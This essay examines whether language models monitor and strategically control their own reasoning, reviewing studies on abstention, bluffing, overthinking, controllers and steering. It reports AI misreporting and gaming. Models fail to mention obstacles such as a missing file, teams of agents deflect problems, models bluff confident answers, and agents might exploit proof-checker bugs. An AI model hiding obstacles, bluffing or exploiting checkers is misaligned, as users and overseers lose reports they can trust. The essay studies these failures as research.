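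Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers after AI models became very good at looking for them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one try this without being asked. He built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

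### Where agents still need help

Software tests rarely cover everything that matters about a change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is evidence that models aren't ready to direct most of this work alone.

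The figure is hard to interpret, though, because "steer or contribute" could cover anything from a comment on priorities to a complete redesign. The Fermat run would also count as steered on a strict reading, since Peng told the agents which parts to hurry. Engineers may also step in because they know what the company wants, which a model can't work out by reasoning better.

People can steer an AI system well only if they know what is going wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A model might notice the missing file, work around it and produce something plausible, giving the user no reason to check.

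A model may notice an obstacle and still not report it. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could often report obstacles but didn't do so by default. This fits the view that models have some strategic control but don't reliably use it unless prompted.

Adding instances of a model doesn't automatically add checking. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help.

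A team can be less likely than a single agent to check a risky step. Suppose a single agent checks the step 90% of the time, while each of five agents on a team checks it independently 20% of the time. The chance that anyone on the team checks it is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A lead who checked 90% of the time would raise that chance to at least 90%, whatever the others did.

This may help explain why reviewing worked in the Fermat run, where particular agents reviewed particular statements. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied safety, not mathematics, and the Fermat run had no comparison run without reviewers.

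### Whether a system's control counts as the model's

These successes arguably count against the claim that models themselves lack strategic control. The agent that approved the false lemma and the agent that later found the error were both instances of Claude. If instances of a model can divide up a project, criticise each other's plans and drop bad ones, the model seems to contribute some strategic control.

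People also rely on outside help. After Wiles announced his proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic. He spent a year trying to fix it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, and succeeded by returning to an approach he had discarded. Needing this help doesn't show that Wiles couldn't direct his own reasoning. Asking for a second opinion at the right time is part of strategic control, as in Johnson and colleagues' example of the cardiologist.

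The other answer is that the claim concerns what the model does itself, and the Fermat project is good evidence of how much outside help it needed. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maintains a graph of every theorem and the theorems it depends on. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the lab that hosts the platform, adds that the earlier agents had duplicated one another's work. As with the harness that raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, the improvement came from changes outside the model.

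This answer is right that the system's achievements don't all belong to the model, but the agents still chose what to attempt next, using the graph's record of which theorems remained open. So the platform did much of the monitoring while the agents kept a good deal of the control. Losing track of 30,000 theorems is also partly a failure of memory, and a person working without notes would do no better.

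The long projects therefore show that AI systems can direct long work, and they are very strong evidence that models have at least some strategic control. They are much weaker evidence that a single model could direct work of that length alone, or that it would detect its own mistakes without a proof checker like Lean.

Researchers could measure what each part contributes by removing one at a time, and they could do this on a smaller project than Fermat. Anthropic researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem on Prove2Me in three days, using three consumer subscriptions. They could repeat this without the graph, without reviewers, or with Lean checking only the finished proof. The last version matters most for predicting how agents will do in other fields. A team planning a hospital's reorganisation, for example, might have good records and plenty of reviewers but no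 program that could reject a bad plan before it was carried out.

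## Why control falls short

There are five main explanations for why models that have usable signals about their own reasoning don't reliably act on them. Four concern what models learn from in training, and one concerns the design of the network. More than one can be true. A modest amount of different training should help if the cause is training, but it shouldn't help much if the cause is the design.

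### Text leaves out most of the thinking

Language models learn by predicting text, which contains a lot of reasoning but little about how people manage it. A textbook proof, for example, records the steps that worked but rarely mentions the approaches the mathematician dropped or when she decided to check a lemma. She may not have noticed these decisions herself, because mental skills become automatic with practice.

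If this is right, checking and changing course should be rare in ordinary text, and a model trained on more examples of both should learn to use them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested both predictions with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

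Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out about equally bad at the game. After identical reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely), Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, and even before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama, which hardly did either.

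The researchers then gave Llama a little extra training on example solutions that contained these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, but examples with placeholder tokens instead of reasoning left Llama at 30% to 35%. So Llama seems to have lacked the habits, rather than correct solutions to learn from or room to think. This is good evidence that the ability was missing, though a little training was enough to add it.

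Gandhi and colleagues also found that checking and backtracking were infrequent in 200,000 mathematical documents. When they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics selected for these habits, it again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. Training on an equally large selection with few of the habits helped much less.

One weakness is that a larger Qwen model rewrote both selections as worked solutions, so it may have passed on some of its own habits. Countdown also involves so much trial and error that a player who drops failed attempts will do well, even with no particular skill at judging when an approach is failing. Reasoning models now learn partly from traces that do record checks and changes of course, so this explanation should matter less for them than for the small models in the experiment.

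Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. Its checking became harder to see as it got better at the game, which also happens in people.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep bluffing because developers tune them to do well on tests like these. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives it partial credit but may still score it below an answer that contains made-up facts.

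They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. With this formula, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. A model that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should abstain.

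If this explanation is correct, rewarding only right answers should make models more accurate but less willing to abstain. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that this typically happens in mathematics. It also describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to abstain. The model scored 74.9 out of 100 for abstaining on the right questions when the prompt invited it to, but only 62.3 with an ordinary prompt. It had learned to abstain but relied partly on a reminder, as we would expect if it had the ability but did not always use it.

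The explanation also fits the behaviour of Wang and colleagues' models, which kept answering even when an error lost them a hundred points. Models may keep a habit they learned under one kind of scoring even when the prompt specifies another.

In at least some cases, models seem to bluff even though they can tell that they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Answers that vary this much suggest that the model's probabilities were spread over many dates, so it probably had a sign that it didn't know the answer.

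A bigger problem is that the explanation covers only one decision, whether to abstain. Right-or-wrong grading discourages abstaining, but it rewards most other kinds of good control, because a model that checks a doubtful step or drops a hopeless method will get more answers right. So this grading can't explain why models fail to do those things.

### Rewards that need an answer key

Verifiable rewards strengthen whatever tends to come before a right answer. If rereading a calculation catches errors, traces that include rereading will earn more rewards, and the model will learn to reread more. But no program can grade advice about whether to move to another city for a job. Models trained this way may therefore learn to check their work only on problems that have an answer key. That would explain why *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* found that models monitored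 their reasoning less on ill-structured problems.

In the Countdown experiment, Llama first learned four habits. Reinforcement learning then strengthened two, checking and backtracking, but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. A habit that adds little in one kind of task can fade even if it would be useful elsewhere.

However, narrow training sometimes has broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 trivia questions to train models to state confidence that matches their consistency, or how well their repeated answers to the same question agree. They tested the models on ten sets of questions, including mathematics.

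They compared two kinds of training. The ordinary kind rewarded responses in which the stated confidence matched. In the new kind, the model also had to predict how well its confidence would match. If *F* is the share of sentences in a response with matching confidence and *G* is the model's prediction of that share, its accuracy at judging itself is

Z = 1 − (G − F)².

For responses that matched better than average, the researchers multiplied the extra credit for matching by 1 + Z, which would double the credit if the model's prediction were perfect. If the model had predicted that 90% of the sentences would match and half did, Z would be 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and the multiplier would be 1.84.

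The table shows how well stated confidence matched consistency, averaged over the ten sets, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With rewards for accurate self-judgement | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The ordinary training carried over to other questions in Llama but not in Qwen. Qwen improved from 0.53 to 0.75 on the kind of trivia it was trained on, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on questions about hallucination. Trained confidence similarly did not generalize in Yax and colleagues' experiments. When training also rewarded self-judgement, both models improved on all ten question sets. So whether a habit spreads depends on what the training rewards as well as which problems it uses.

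The broad improvement suggests that the models had an ability they weren't using. They probably already had some information about their own consistency and learned to report it, since trivia questions are unlikely to have taught them from scratch how sure to be about mathematics.

The researchers caution that better self-assessment is not the same as broad metacognition. They measured the confidence the models reported but didn't test whether the models acted on it. The target was also consistency rather than truth, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer should report high confidence. All ten sets had answers that a grader could mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better self-assessment would extend to ill-structured problems.

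### Thinking that costs nothing

In the simplest kind of training, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 5,000. This reward does not penalise needless steps, such as checking 2 plus 3 for the tenth time, and training will favour longer traces if they are even slightly more accurate.

The obvious test is to penalize long reasoning. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training or controlling a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows averages over three sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy on the hardest set, 30 problems from the AIME competition.

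| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 5,691 | 64.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no charge for length | 81.7% | 6,698 | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 80.7% | 3,573 | 55.0% |
| Training to exit reasoning early | 84.7% | 3,194 | 64.4% |
| Separate controller, 1.5 billion parameters | 85.7% | 3,831 | 66.7% |
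| Separate controller, 3 billion parameters | 87.0% | 3,941 | 70.0% |

On grade-school problems, the length penalty had the effect this explanation predicts. The model's token use fell from 2,129 to 775, and its accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.7%. On the AIME problems, the model apparently also cut reasoning it needed, and its accuracy fell by more than nine points. With only 30 problems, that is about three more wrong answers, so some of the drop could be noise. Training the model to exit its reasoning early saved even more tokens and didn't lower its accuracy.

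The lack of a penalty for time is therefore a good explanation for overthinking on easy questions, but a poor one for giving up too soon or sticking with a bad method, since neither saves anything the model had an incentive to save. The AIME result also suggests that a model can learn to use less time without learning where to use it.

### One network for everything

The last explanation is the design of language models, which have no separate part that supervises their reasoning. The same network writes and evaluates each step, and it does a fixed amount of computation per token, whether the token is a comma or the start of a decision to abandon the proof. Dong and colleagues argue that generating text this way hinders self-monitoring, and that models need an explicit controller.

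Meta-R1, their system, uses a second, smaller language model as the controller. It works in three stages:

1. Before the main model starts, the controller lists the known facts, the goal and the constraints. It rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and this rating sets the style of reasoning and a limit on the number of steps.
2. While the main model works, the system counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively". If they become too frequent, the controller looks for errors, loops and aimless switching, and inserts advice into the trace.
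3. If the main model reaches its limit, the system makes it answer.

The controllers raised the average accuracy of two reasoning models by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points and cut their token use by 24% to 33%. The advice in the second stage mattered most for accuracy. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 95.9% to 94.5%. Removing either of the other stages barely changed accuracy but increased token use by about 40%.

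The controller is also an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time with no supervisor of its own, so these gains don't show that the design was at fault. The controller doesn't need to be a strong model either, since one with 14 billion parameters did almost no better than one with 3 billion. If a small language model can supervise reasoning when that is its only job, the basic design doesn't rule out supervision. Training the main model to exit early also came within a point of the smaller controller's accuracy, with fewer tokens and no controller.

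Defenders of the current design can also point out that models can extend and redirect their computation by writing. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through the word letter by letter and found the only D. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the difference came from training and writing the steps down, not from a new design.

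The content of the writing matters, though. The placeholder tokens in the Countdown experiment gave Llama as much extra computation as real reasoning but didn't help.

Writing also has a drawback, because a model's mistakes stay in the text it continues from. Cao and colleagues normally hid earlier reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when their harness asked for another attempt. When they showed it the full reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 47% to 40%. They tested this on only 100 questions, so the drop could be chance, but it fits the evidence that errors in a model's context lead to more errors. In both Meta-R1 and this harness, something outside the original train of thought judges the work. That separation may matter more than using a different kind of network.

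### An absent or an unused ability

Most of these interventions involve training, which can add a skill or bring out an existing one. A higher score afterwards doesn't show which happened. Training a model on one use of a signal and testing it on another is more informative.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence already matched the uncertainty in its answers better than chance. The researchers then trained it on a version of the Delegate Game, where it only had to choose between answering a question and passing it on. Its stated confidence also came to match its uncertainty more closely, even though the training contained no confidence ratings.

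The model's stated confidence also improved when it learned to delegate, which suggests that both depend on the same internal signal and that training made the signal easier to use. If delegation were a separate trick, there would be little reason for stated confidence to improve. Changing the related activations also altered the model's reported confidence but had little effect on its accuracy. This evidence favours the view that the model already had the ability but wasn't using it, though the signal was weak before training.

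Steering involves no training. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that asked the same question but described the model differently, for example as an experienced mathematical expert or as a small model that often makes mistakes. They found a direction in the activations that separated the two descriptions, and added it while the model solved grade-school mathematics problems. Steering Qwen3-14B towards "expert" raised its accuracy from 25% to 44%. Steering a 30-billion-parameter model towards quick answers made its responses 28% shorter and raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

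This is probably weaker evidence of an unused ability than it seems, even though steering can't teach a model any mathematics. The 25% is suspiciously low, since Elenjical and colleagues got more than 90% on the same benchmark from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. Something other than low self-assessment probably caused most of the failures. If long responses were hitting a length limit, for instance, anything that made the model finish sooner would have raised its score. The 25% may also come from steering the model towards "often makes mistakes", because the study's main measure compares the two extremes rather than the normal model with the improved one.

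The direction may not represent self-assessment either. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could tell the two descriptions apart 90% of the time after only the first layer. That early, the classifier was probably detecting the wording of the prompt rather than a judgement the model had formed about itself.

The same study reports that models represent whether their reader is an expert but don't act on it, since steering that representation changed almost nothing. This would be monitoring without control. However, when the researchers steered all six directions they had found at once, the largest change in their biggest model was in how it wrote for its audience. That test used only 16 questions, so neither result is very reliable. Kumaran and colleagues found better evidence that an internal signal can affect a decision. When they steered Gemma's confidence, the model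 abstained more or less often depending on which way they steered it.

Ji-An and Xiong (2025) reported in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that models could learn to report and control some of their own activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) used a stricter test, with targets that a model can't reach just by using information in the text, and found small, inconsistent effects across four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. This suggests that those models lack the ability to control their reasoning strategically. But a model could have that ability and still fail such a severe test, just as a student who can't adjust particular neurons can still decide to recheck an answer.

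Cao and colleagues' harness is the strongest evidence that a capable model can have an ability it does not use. The harness improved Sonnet's results without changing its network, and the largest gains came on questions where Sonnet already had low confidence. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can lack the ability, but it used a model with only 3 billion parameters that had not yet learned to reason at length. The two results are compatible because a small model may have to acquire habits that a larger one already has but often does not use.

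### Whether people are the right standard

People also fail to act on what they know. Students bluff in exams, and the people in MetaLoop were too afraid of losses to make good bets based on their own confidence. We don't conclude from such failures that people lack strategic control, so the same failures alone don't show that models lack it.

Kalai and colleagues note that people learn outside school to admit ignorance, since someone who invents a friend's birthday will soon be embarrassed. Models, by contrast, are judged mainly by exams. Some exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also used penalties to discourage guessing. If people need these lessons, a model's bluffing may reflect its training more than any inability to admit ignorance.

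Human performance is an imperfect guide to how much control a model should have. A person who checks a long calculation four times gets tired and has less time for other work, while a model can often repeat a check for a few cents. A model that checks its work only as often as a typical person does may therefore be checking far too little. Its mistakes can also affect more people, because the same bad habit appears in its answers to every user.

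A more useful standard is how well the model could have done with the signals it already had. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-nano would have avoided most of its losses by following its own stated confidence. Not doing so was a failure of control, whether or not people would have done better.

However, a model whose confidence is no better than chance has no useful signal to follow, so it could show no gap by this standard and still make terrible decisions. Researchers would need to measure the quality of that signal separately. Human comparisons that use only final scores don't measure it either.
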